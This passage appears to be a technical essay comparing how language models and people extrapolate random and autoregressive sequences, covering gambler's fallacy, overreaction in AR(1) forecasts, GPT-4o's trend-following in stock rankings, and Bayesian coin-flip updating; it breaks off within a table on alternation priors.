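# How language models extrapolate sequences with and without structure, and what that reveals about their priors

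## How people read random sequences, and how a forecast is scored

Sequence extrapolation means continuing a series of observations past its last known value, such as predicting the next coin flip, next month's sales or tomorrow's share price. The known values alone don't determine what comes next. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule "add two", but they also fit countless other rules and could have come up by chance. A forecaster therefore has to rely on a prior, which is what they expect before seeing the sequence, including which kinds of rule seem likely.

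Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people extrapolate sequences, and have found fairly regular errors. People see trends in series that have none, and they misjudge when a process has changed. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of mostly human writing, can also continue a series of numbers. There are three candidate explanations of how they do it. They may inherit human habits from their training text. They may learn from the data in the prompt, starting from a preference for simple rules. Or they may copy earlier stretches of the sequence and give more weight to recent values. Telling these explanations apart requires series with a known best forecast, and human results on the same series.

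### Processes with a known best forecast

Outcomes are independent when the earlier ones carry no information about the later ones. After five heads, a fair coin still lands heads half the time.

*How do people predict a random walk?*, by Spicer, Zhu and colleagues, defines a random walk as a sequence in which each point is a random movement from the preceding value alone. The steps are independent of one another, but each level depends on the one before it, so a walk at 140 will be somewhere near 140 next time. The best forecast of the next level is therefore the last level, and the past direction doesn't help predict the next one, even if a chart of the walk seems to trend.

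The AR(1) process covers the ground between these two cases. Each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus a constant and random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρxₜ + εₜ

Here μ is the long-run mean, ε is noise that averages zero, and ρ (rho) is the persistence. When ρ is 0, every value is an independent draw around μ, and when ρ is 1, the process is a random walk.

When the mean is zero, the best forecast s steps ahead is ρˢxₜ, because the noise averages out. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10 for the next step and 2 for the step after. A forecaster who says 25 for the next step behaves as if ρ were 25/50, or 0.5, which is the forecaster's implied persistence. Since this exceeds the true 0.2, the forecast is an overreaction, meaning it moves more with the latest value than the process warrants. An implied persistence below the true ρ would be an underreaction.

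### Streaks, and why one person can hold both fallacies

The gambler's fallacy is the expectation that a streak in independent outcomes will reverse. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, give the example of a roulette player who sees five reds in a row and then puts the chance of another red below its true value of about 0.47. The hot-hand belief is the expectation that a streak will continue. A basketball fan who has just seen a player make five shots thinks the sixth is more likely to go in than the player's average suggests. This belief is a fallacy only if the shots are independent, and they may not be. Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, cites evidence of real streaks in professional basketball, baseball, darts, golf and tennis.

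People show that they expect reversals when they invent random sequences. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, tabulates experiments by Rapoport and Budescu in which people simulated coin tosses or card draws. They switched outcomes about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected from independent draws. They repeated an outcome 46% of the time after it had occurred once, 38% after two in a row and about 30% after three or more. Rabin warns that such tasks are hard to interpret because the instructions seldom explicitly ask for independent draws.

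Rabin's explanation starts from the "law of small numbers", Tversky and Kahneman's name for the belief that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. In Rabin's model, the observer's only mistake is to treat independent outcomes as draws from a small urn without replacement. Suppose the urn holds five balls marked heads and five marked tails. After one head, four of the nine remaining balls are heads, so the observer gives a second head a 44% chance. After two heads the chance of another is 37.5%, and after three it is 29%. These figures are surprisingly close to Rapoport and Budescu's, but the urn size is only illustrative, so the match should not be given much weight.

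The same urn also produces belief in the hot hand when the observer does not know the underlying rate. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three times in four, and then sees two heads. With independent flips, two heads have a probability of 1/4 from the fair coin and 9/16 from the biased one, so the chance that the coin is biased should rise from 50% to 69%. An observer who imagines drawing from a four-ball urn without replacement gives two heads a probability of only 1/6 from the fair coin (2/4 × 1/3) and 1/2 from the biased one (3/4 × 2/3), and so becomes 75% sure that the coin is biased. Rabin assumes that the urn is refilled every two draws, so this observer gives the next flip a 69% chance of heads, where correct reasoning gives 67%. The excess is small after two flips, but it favours continuing the streak, and it comes from the same belief that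 made a known fair coin seem due for tails.

Rabin also argues that an investor who watches many equally average analysts for two years each will see more of them succeed in both years than the urn model predicts, and will conclude that some are more skilled than others.

If this account is right, people's predictions should depend a good deal on what they think is producing the outcomes. Rao and Hastie tested that in six experiments. Participants saw sequences of eight outcomes and were told that they came from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. The experimenters also varied how much participants knew about the underlying rate. Most often, participants expected repetition more strongly as the streak grew. The exception was a mechanical device with a fixed, known rate of one half, where participants leaned towards reversal.

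In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, telling one group that they came from dice, another that they came from a human forecaster and a third that they came from an AI model. People in every group were more willing to count on another success when the sequence contained more successes, but the effect was much smaller for dice. When the number of successes was the same, the dice group was about 14 percentage points less willing to count on another if the successes came late rather than early. The timing made almost no difference in the other two groups. The dice group did not know the success rate, so people do not seem to need to know the rate to expect a reversal.

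Which fallacy people show may also depend on how the question is asked. Bradley showed 201 people the results of 14 coin tosses, told them truthfully how the tosses were produced, and asked about the fifteenth in two ways. They followed the gambler's fallacy when they bet on the outcome, but leaned towards the hot hand when they stated how often heads would come up. Whether they saw the tosses as a string of letters or as a graph made no significant difference. Rao and Hastie similarly found a stronger bias towards reversal when participants had to choose an outcome than when they rated a probability.

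### Predicting the next step of a random walk

Streaks are one feature of a sequence that can mislead. Another is how often it has recently changed direction. Bloomfield and Hales (2002), in *Predicting the next step of a random walk*, ran two experiments on this with MBA students. They were testing a theory of investors that Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny had set out in *Investor Sentiment*. In that theory a company's earnings really follow a random walk, but investors believe that earnings move between two regimes, one in which changes tend to reverse and one in which they tend to continue. Investors therefore use recent reversals as evidence of which regime they are in. The students behaved much as the theory predicts: after many reversals they expected the last move to reverse, and after few they expected it to continue. (Whether people can detect a regime shift that really happens is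 a separate matter.)

The original study had a small sample, which *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022) gives as 38 students. The 2022 study repeated the task with 81 undergraduates in Singapore. The researchers explained to participants what a random walk is, including that recognisable patterns almost always appear in one and that statistical models still cannot predict the next step. Each participant then saw 16 charts, eight of them mirror images of the other eight. For each chart, participants received a bet that paid 100 points if the next step went up and nothing if it went down, and they named a price for selling it back. The payment rule gave them an incentive to name the price they thought the bet was worth. The bet is worth 50 points on average, so a price above 50 after a rise means the participant expects the rise to continue.

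Prices leaned towards continuation by an average of 4.9 points on charts with at most one reversal and 4.4 points on charts with three or four. With six or seven reversals, the average was −1.0, which is not reliably different from zero. Each additional reversal reduced the lean by about 1.2 points.

Bao and colleagues describe this as a successful replication, and the direction of the effect did replicate. The evidence that people expect reversals is weaker, because a choppy chart mostly removed the belief in a trend without creating a clear belief in a turn. Reactions also varied a lot between individual charts. The chart with no reversals drew a reaction of 15 points, while one of those with a single reversal drew −7. The tendency to follow trends did not look like a stable trait either, since participants who did so in this task were no more likely to do so when forecasting real share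 prices.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Bloomfield and Hales with language models. It would take little compute, and any systematic departure from 50% in a model's forecasts would be an error.

### How far people overreact

Up-or-down predictions show the direction of a bias but only roughly show its size. The most useful human benchmark for size is *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021). In its baseline experiment, 207 online participants each forecast one AR(1) process with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, a mean of zero and noise with a volatility of 20. The instructions called it a "stable random process". Participants first saw 40 past values. Then, in each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and saw one more. They earned more the closer their forecasts came to the outcomes.

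Afrouzi and colleagues measured implied persistence by regression. At each level of ρ they fitted a straight line to all the forecasts,

forecast of xₜ₊₁ = c + ρ̂xₜ + error,

where the slope ρ̂ is the implied persistence. A forecaster who knew the process would have a slope equal to ρ. The last two columns below turn the slopes into forecasts for the case where the last value was 50, leaving out the constant c.

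| Actual persistence | Implied persistence | Best forecast after 50 | Forecast at the implied persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 20 | 38.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 40 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |

People adjust to the process, since the second column rises with the first, but they adjust too little, and the gap is largest when there is least to extrapolate. Even when the last value carried no information, participants included nearly half of it in their forecasts.

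Lack of data does not explain this, because an ordinary regression on the values participants had already seen gives about the true persistence. Lack of statistical training does not seem to explain it either. Afrouzi and colleagues ran a further experiment with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, and telling half of them that the process was AR(1) made no discernible difference to their errors.

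In the experiments, overreaction grew with the forecast horizon, which a simple mistake about ρ would not explain. Someone who believed that ρ was 0.5 would forecast 25 for the next step after a value of 50, but only about 1.6 for five steps ahead, so their overreaction would fade. Afrouzi and colleagues favour the explanation that recalling older data takes effort, so the latest value influences people's estimate of the long-run mean. In line with this, overreaction shrank when the screen showed a red line at zero, and when participants had to click on the value from ten rounds back before forecasting. Implied persistence is therefore best read as a description of behaviour, since a forecaster can have an implied persistence of 0.45 without holding any belief about ρ.

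Implied persistence can miss trend-following when a sequence is close to a random walk. A forecaster who always adds half of the last step to the last value is extrapolating a trend at every step. On a long random walk, however, the slope of these forecasts on the last value stays close to 1, because the levels vary far more than the single steps do. An implied persistence of 0.99 is therefore compatible with substantial trend-following, and detecting it requires measuring how forecasts respond to the last change.

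### Scoring forecasts when the process is unknown

Implied persistence also needs a process that really is AR(1) and forecasters who have seen nothing but its past values. Outside the laboratory neither condition usually holds, and economists often use the error-on-revision coefficient b instead. It comes from comparing two forecasts of the same future value, one made now and one made a period earlier:

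outcome − current forecast = a + b × (current forecast − earlier forecast) + error

If the outcome lands 4 below the new forecast on average whenever forecasters raise a forecast by 10, b is −0.4. Researchers read a negative b as overreaction, meaning that forecasters revised too far, and a positive b as underreaction. In surveys of professional economic forecasters, b tends to be more negative for less persistent series, which matches the experiment. Afrouzi and colleagues found the same pattern in stock analysts' forecasts of company sales, although the analysts underreacted for most companies.

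They also list reasons to distrust b. When a process has little persistence and forecasts are nearly rational, the forecasts hardly change from one period to the next, so the regression has too little variation to estimate b well. In their simulations, the estimates became very imprecise when persistence was below 0.5. The size of b also depends on earlier forecasts, so it does not directly measure the degree of overreaction.

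Noise in the forecasts is a more serious problem, because it can push b below zero even when the forecaster isn't overreacting. Suppose outcomes are independent with a mean of zero, and a forecaster ignores the latest value and predicts zero plus fresh random noise each time. Upward noise raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, so the regression gives a b of −0.5, which looks like heavy overreaction. The implied persistence of the same forecasts is 0, which is correct. This problem matters when b is applied to language models, because their answers are usually generated with deliberate randomness.

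### Getting a forecast out of a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. A researcher can turn these probabilities into a forecast in several ways, which may give different results.

The most direct method is to read the model's probabilities. After a row of coin flips, the probability on "heads" is the model's forecast for the next flip, with no sampling noise. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) applies this to patterned sequences by adding up the probability that a model gives to all valid continuations. The method is harder to use with numbers, which may take several tokens, and it requires access to probabilities that companies do not always provide.

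Alternatively, the researcher can let the model produce a number by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Each number is one draw from the model's distribution, so the researcher needs the average or median of many draws to estimate the distribution's centre.

The third way is to have the model reason in writing and then state an answer. The reasoning may change the forecast, and it does not always match the number given. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) describes simulated markets in which agents running on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, forecast prices and explained their forecasts. The explanations consistently followed the trend. But at a point where forecasts had begun to turn, one agent still wrote that it predicted a further rise, and its number did not fit the text. The paper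 attributes the mismatch to noise from a high temperature setting. Bradley's subjects reversed their bias between a bet and a stated frequency, so a model's token probabilities and its reasoned answers may not show the same bias either.

A language model's prior is the set of expectations its weights produce before the prompt supplies any data. Training sets these weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so no one writes the prior in by hand. Researchers can sometimes observe part of it directly. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that Llama 3, a model from Meta, began 97.4% of its simulated coin-flip sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. Llama 3.1 splits text into tokens in the same way but does not show this pattern, so the difference must come from training. The simulated flips are only indirect evidence of what Llama 3 would predict for a real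 coin, because inventing a typical-looking sequence is a different task from forecasting an actual one.

A language model can adapt to the data in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Its forecast therefore mixes its prior with what it has learned from the sequence, and a single forecast cannot separate the two. If a model shows an implied persistence of 0.45 on independent draws, as people do, it might have started out expecting persistent series, or it might give extra weight to the latest value whatever the series looks like. Comparing forecasts at different sequence lengths can help distinguish these explanations, because an expectation that responds to evidence should fade as the draws accumulate, while a fixed weight on the latest value should not. Afrouzi and colleagues' participants had seen 40 values before their first forecast and nearly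 80 by their last, but their forecasts came hardly any closer to those of a simple regression.

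## The case that language models inherit the human habit of extending trends

People write a great deal about markets and performance, and in much of it they assume that trends will continue. A language model trained to predict such text has to reproduce that expectation along with the facts. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the fullest account of this inheritance explanation. The text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, includes financial journalism, analysts' commentary, transcripts of company earnings calls and posts from investment forums. Developers then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. If those people expect trends to continue, they may favor answers that predict this, which would strengthen the habit.

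But text about markets also contains the opposite lesson. Researchers have known since at least 1990 that shares which have just done well tend to do slightly worse soon afterwards. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that two early papers on these reversals have more than 6,000 citations between them. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they studied, can summarise that research and lists extrapolation among investors' typical mistakes. So it was not obvious beforehand which lesson its forecasts would reflect.

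### Ranking stocks by their past returns

The human forecasts in the study came from Forcerank, a website that ran contests in which people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the coming week. Chen and colleagues used 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017, with about 12 participants each. They gave GPT-4o the last 12 weekly returns of the same ten stocks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank them. The correlation between its ranks and the participants' average ranks was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

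Chen and colleagues then estimated how much weight each past week's return had in the rankings, and how that return related to the stocks' later performance. The table restates their estimates as the effect of one extra percentage point of return in a given week. It omits the five earliest weeks, and "no clear effect" marks estimates that are not significant even at the 10% level.

| Week of the extra return | People's ranking (places) | GPT-4o's ranking (places) | Actual return next week (percentage points) |
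|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +0.13 | +0.39 | no clear effect |
| 2nd latest | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3rd latest | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| 4th latest | +0.03 | no clear effect | −0.03 |
| 5th latest | +0.02 | +0.01 | no clear effect |
| 6th latest | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 7th latest | +0.02 | no clear effect | +0.05 |

Both people and GPT-4o favoured recent winners, and GPT-4o did so more strongly. GPT-4o put almost all its weight on the latest week's return, which had no clear effect on later real returns in either direction. Chen and colleagues stress the contrast with the real returns, which partly reversed, but relying mostly on a number that carried little information is a milder mistake than betting against a known reversal. GPT-4o's rankings predicted the following week's returns poorly. The relation was slightly negative on average, but too weak to distinguish from zero in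 most of the paper's regressions.

GPT-4o's forecasts also have little in common with people's beyond favouring last week's winners. When Chen and colleagues replaced the returns with each stock's rank among the ten, last week's rank had a weight of 0.91 in GPT-4o's forecasts, and past ranks explained 84% of the variation in them. GPT-4o therefore came close to sorting the stocks by last week's returns. In people's forecasts, last week's rank had a weight of 0.30. If favouring last week's winners were the only thing the two had in common, their correlation would be about 0.30 × 0.91, or 0.27, almost all of the observed 0.28. Once the regression includes past ranks, people's forecasts don't help to predict GPT-4o's.

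The task also didn't allow the answer that the returns were uninformative. A forecaster who believed this would still have to rank the stocks, and last week's order would be as good as any other. But GPT-4o's average stated confidence in its rankings was 73%, which is hard to reconcile with that belief.

GPT-4o might have memorised what these stocks did, even without their names, so Chen and colleagues ran new contests with returns from 2024, after the model's training data ended. An extra percentage point of return in the latest week raised a stock by 0.26 places in GPT-4o's ranking, compared with 0.23 in similar contests from 2023, so memory does not seem to explain the pattern.

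### Charts, labels and other models

Showing GPT-4o price charts instead of numbers weakened the tendency but did not remove it. The effect of the latest week fell from 0.39 places to 0.06, and the weights declined smoothly the further back the week. The weights may be smaller because weekly returns are harder to read off a chart of daily prices. But the link with people's rankings almost vanished, with the coefficient falling from 0.28 to 0.05.

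When Chen and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows, the latest value still moved a stock by 0.39 places per point. They conclude that GPT-4o extrapolates from financial data in general. This is slightly at odds with the idea that the habit comes from talk about share prices, although commentary on cash flows may well extend trends too. A label from outside finance, such as rainfall, would have been a better test.

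In a different task, used to compare models, each model received 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and predicted whether the market would go up, stay level or go down over the next six months. Across 438 months, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gave the latest month the most weight. Gao and colleagues found extrapolation in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, as well.

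Separately trained models could behave alike because they learned from the same human habits or because next-token training itself produces the tendency. GPT-4o agreed less with people than with the other models. Its correlation with a survey of American individual investors works out at about 0.41, although those investors had much more information than the 12 numbers given to the model.

### Whether the extrapolation is a mistake

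Giving past returns some weight can be reasonable. In the contest data, returns from six and seven weeks back did tend to continue, so a forecaster who doesn't know the process might expect a little momentum. A forecaster who doesn't know a stock's average return also has to estimate it from the past values, which gives each of them a positive weight in the forecast.

Chen and colleagues' best reply comes from simulated series. They generated sets of 12 monthly returns from AR(1) processes, with a persistence ρ ranging from −0.9 to 0.9, and asked GPT-4o the same six-month question. A negative ρ means that a return above the mean tends to be followed by one below it. If the latest return is x above a known mean, the expected total over the next six months changes by

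(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶)x

This is about 4.2x when ρ is 0.9, zero when ρ is 0 and −0.2x when ρ is −0.9. A forecaster who understood the process would therefore respond very differently in the three cases, but GPT-4o responded almost the same way in each. On a scale from −1 for "down" to 1 for "up", its answer rose by 0.66, 0.64 and 0.59 respectively when the latest month was ten percentage points better.

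The three-way answer records direction but not size, so it could miss some adjustment between the positive values of ρ. That doesn't explain the failure to reverse direction at −0.9, where the returns visibly alternate. Estimating an unknown mean doesn't explain the result either. With independent returns, that would give all 12 months equal weight, but the latest month had nearly four times the weight of the earliest. On this evidence, GPT-4o's extrapolation is an error, at least for short series of returns.

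The same result also suggests a difference between GPT-4o and people. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o, like people, overreacts most to the least persistent series. But any forecaster that puts a fixed weight on the latest value would show that pattern. The participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' study adjusted their forecasts to the process, though too little. However, they saw longer series, which gave them a better chance to learn.

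### Ranges that are too narrow, and prompts that barely help

People tend to be overconfident in their forecasts as well as too ready to extend trends. If GPT-4o had inherited all of investors' habits, it should be overconfident too. Chen and colleagues gave it up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return and a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Over about 500 such cases, the range contained the actual return 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns. GPT-4o was overconfident, but much less so than the chief financial officers in an earlier survey, whose 80% ranges for the whole market's return contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

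Most of the excess misses were on the upside, with 19% of outcomes above the range and 11% below it. GPT-4o's forecasts were still too optimistic on average, at 2.0% a month compared with 1.4% for past returns, and fewer than 1% of them were negative. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, it gave 4.1%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

The size of the overconfidence is uncertain. An earlier version of the same paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), used 10,000 cases and found that GPT-4o's ranges contained the outcome 76.9% of the time, against 79.0% for ranges from past data. That gap of about two percentage points grew to nearly nine in the later version, which does not explain the change.

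Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the extrapolation by adding instructions to the six-month question. In the original version, ten extra percentage points in the latest month raised GPT-4o's answer by 0.92. Asking it to think step by step barely changed this (0.91), and telling it to avoid human biases raised it slightly, to 0.97. Asking it to apply a suitable model lowered the figure to 0.76. The most effective prompt contained a summary of research on investors' extrapolation, a warning that such expectations predict returns badly, and an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern would reverse. With that prompt, the figure fell by roughly 30%, to 0.62. The prompts had little effect on the ranges.

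In a January 2026 talk, Green argued that fixing the problem requires changing the model itself, according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*. He also described current systems as an odd mixture of human imitator and expert. The prompt results do suggest that the tendency is built into the model's weights and doesn't depend on unlucky wording. But we can't learn much from them about where it came from, because a preference for simple rules or a tendency to copy recent values would also be in the weights.

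### Where the models differ from people

GPT-4o did not share investors' stronger reaction to recent losses than to recent gains, a difference that might not be expected if it had inherited their habits. Among participants in the ranking contests, a one-point loss in the latest week lowered a stock by 0.17 places, while a one-point gain raised it by only 0.10. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.36 for a loss and 0.41 for a gain. It resembled people only in its response to older weeks, where losses generally had more influence than gains.

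The other difference is in how the chart format affects forecasts. In an earlier experiment, people were less optimistic when they saw a bar chart of returns than when they saw a line chart of prices. GPT-4o was much more optimistic with the return chart, and its forecasts for the next month were 1.8 percentage points higher. People in that experiment were also more optimistic when forecasting a return than when forecasting a price, but this made no discernible difference to GPT-4o.

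A defender of the inheritance explanation can answer that models learn from what people write, and few people write about how a bar chart affects them. That is a fair answer, but it makes the explanation harder to test. If similarities between human and model forecasts count as evidence for inheritance but differences don't count against it, almost any set of forecasts would fit the explanation.

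### From similar behaviour to a shared cause

When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its forecasts, its answers cited recent positive returns, upward momentum and investor confidence, much as a market commentator would. These explanations are perhaps the most suggestive sign of inheritance, but a model that has learned to write like a commentator will produce them however it arrived at the forecast.

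A researcher could test this directly by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes text in which people expect market trends to continue, and then comparing the models' forecasts. Chen and colleagues could not do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI controls its training.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment that takes a step in this direction for cognitive biases in general. The researchers finetuned the same pretrained models with different random seeds, measured 32 biases each time, and separated the influence of pretraining from that of the instruction data. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. Finding that the habit of extending trends arises in pretraining would not show that models inherit it from humans, because all three explanations of extrapolation allow for that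 origin. During pretraining, a model is exposed to human opinions about trends and also learns to copy and to look for simple patterns.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger models tend to hold more rational beliefs but show more human-like preferences. This pattern poses a further difficulty, because one would not expect it if better imitation of human text simply meant more human error.

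### Markets populated by models

In a market, unlike in the ranking contests, forecasts affect returns, so a trend can become real because enough traders expect it. Researchers study this with people in laboratory markets, and several groups have now replaced the people with language models.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* compares two such markets, each with six forecasters and 50 rounds. In the positive-feedback market, high forecasts push the price up:

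price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise

In the negative-feedback market they push it down:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

Both markets settle at 60 if everyone forecasts 60. In the original experiments, people followed trends under positive feedback, adding on average 0.67 of the last price change to their forecasts, but added nothing under negative feedback. Agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same difference. GPT-4's trend-following was about as strong as people's and GPT-3.5's was stronger, though the agents varied less from one another than people do.

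This matches human behavior more closely than anything in the ranking contests, since it concerns when to extrapolate as well as how much. But a sensible forecaster might do the same. The agents' instructions specified which kind of market they were in, and under positive feedback a rising price can keep rising because the others expect it to.

Newer models vary much more. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through a similar positive-feedback market in which people had produced large bubbles. Some models also produced bubbles, with prices above 300 for an asset worth 60, while some of the most advanced ones settled on the correct price. But when those advanced models were placed among trend-following agents, they began to follow trends too, sometimes at a profit. This looks more like adaptation to the other traders than a fixed habit.

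In two further experiments, agents traded a share as well as forecasting its price. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so a share was worth 14 throughout. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the price very close to 14. Their average squared deviations were 0.8 and 0.5, compared with about 430 for the average price in human markets. GPT-3.5 and xAI's Grok-2 behaved more like people and produced bubbles. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, but GPT-4o's result is striking because the same model sorted stocks by last week's return. The most likely reason is that the instructions allowed it to calculate what the share was worth. GPT-4o may also have learned the textbook answer from its training text, since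 the design goes back to a famous 1988 experiment.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, reached a different result with 14 models in nearly the same market. Their agents forecast prices by extrapolating from past returns, weighting recent ones most, and some markets formed bubbles. Prompts designed to suppress these tendencies made the bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts designed to encourage them made the bubbles larger, so instructions seem to have had more effect here than in Chen and colleagues' study.

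Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models picked up these patterns from human writing. In support of this, their agents also showed the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen in price and keep those that have fallen. Neither a preference for simple rules nor a habit of copying recent values would obviously produce that effect. But traders who know that a share is worth 14 also have good reason to sell once its price rises above 14. The disposition effect would be better evidence of inheritance in a market where the agents could not work out the share's value.

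## The case that language models learn from the sequence, starting from a preference for simple rules

A language model may see trends that aren't there because it treats the sequence as evidence about the rule that produced it, without having learned the habit from anyone. On this view, the model starts with many possible rules and gives the simpler ones more weight. As it sees more data, it shifts weight towards the rules that fit, and its forecast is a weighted average of their predictions. Its errors would then come mostly from its starting expectations and much less from how it updates them, so they should shrink as the sequence grows.

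This is a claim about forecasts. A model's forecasts could follow the pattern even if nothing inside the model lists rules and weighs them.

### Updating from coin flips

The easiest case to calculate is a coin with an unknown chance of heads, θ. Bayes' rule gives the new belief about θ, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

belief after the flips ∝ probability of the flips given θ × belief before the flips

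With k heads in n flips, the probability of the flips is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Statisticians often describe the starting belief with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is the forecast for the next flip:

chance of heads = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The numbers a and b therefore work like imaginary flips seen before the real ones. A Beta(7, 3) prior amounts to seven heads and three tails, so the first forecast is 0.7. After 20 real flips with 6 heads, the forecast is (7 + 6)/(10 + 20) = 13/30, or 0.43. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, that forecast is too high, even though the updating was correct. After 200 flips with 60 heads, the forecast would fall to 67/210, or 0.32.

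*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with this formula. Most of the models were small and open, with 2 to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have only been pretrained, and others were trained further to follow instructions. The researchers began a sentence in 50 ways, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the models' probabilities for "heads" and "tails".

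Before seeing any flips, every model leaned towards heads. Telling the base models how often the coin landed heads made little difference, and they generally still put about 60% to 80% on heads. The instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated chance was 0% or 100%. Base models predict text, so if people write about heads more often than tails, 70% could be a good forecast of the next word, and the lean may not be a mistake about coins.

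Flips shown in the prompt influenced the forecasts much more than the stated bias did. Three flips brought the forecasts considerably closer to the coin's true bias, and longer sequences brought them closer still, though a gap remained after 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the deviations come mainly from poor priors, not faulty updating.

The gap at 100 flips is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because a prior worth ten flips would have only 9% of the weight by then. Gupta and colleagues' own estimates suggest that the gap arises because the models discount older flips. The team showed models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through, then fitted a version of the formula that multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. In ordinary updating, γ is 1. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 for Mistral-7B,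 0.49 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.33 for OLMoE.

The discount is larger than the paper's phrase "slight discount factor" suggests. At a γ of 0.88 the counts settle at a total of about 8 flips, and at 0.33 at one and a half, so the latest few outcomes keep affecting the forecast however long the sequence is. But discounting old flips makes sense when a coin has changed, so a fit to an unchanging coin would be a fairer test of ordinary updating.

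### Forecasts that move too far

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did use coins whose odds stayed fixed. It tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The flips arrived one per message. At each check, the prompt also gave the running totals, so the models didn't have to count, and asked for the next flip as a choice between A and B. The study compared the probability the models gave to heads with the forecast from a flat Beta(1, 1) prior.

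The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. The smaller models' forecasts tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0% or 100%. No single Beta prior can explain overshooting in both directions, because the formula always gives a forecast between the starting estimate and the observed share of heads. A forecast above an observed share of 75% requires a starting estimate above 75%, and a forecast below an observed share of 25% requires one below 25%.

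The wording of the question might explain this, though. Someone who believes a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is asked to name the next outcome should say "heads" every time. A model trained to give correct answers could therefore put almost all its probability on heads without being overconfident about the coin. Gupta and colleagues' sentence completions are less susceptible to this problem.

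But the layout of the prompt also affected the error, even though the flips contained the same information in each format. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all 100 in a single message. The differences shrank in larger models.

### Why an alternating sequence can look like a rule

A coin's bias is only one of the things a forecaster may be unsure about. Take the sequence HTHTHTHT. Half of the flips are heads, so someone who considers only the bias will forecast about 50%. But the sequence also fits strict alternation starting with heads. Suppose a forecaster gave that rule a prior of 1 in 100 and a fair coin the other 99. The rule gives these eight flips a probability of 1, and the fair coin gives them a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. Bayes' rule then gives

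P(alternation | HTHTHTHT) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/256) ≈ 0.72

The forecaster should now be 72% sure of alternation. The chance that the next flip is heads is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5, or 86%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows for alternating sequences of three lengths.

| Prior on alternation | Belief after 4 flips | After 8 flips | After 12 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% |
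| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 29% |

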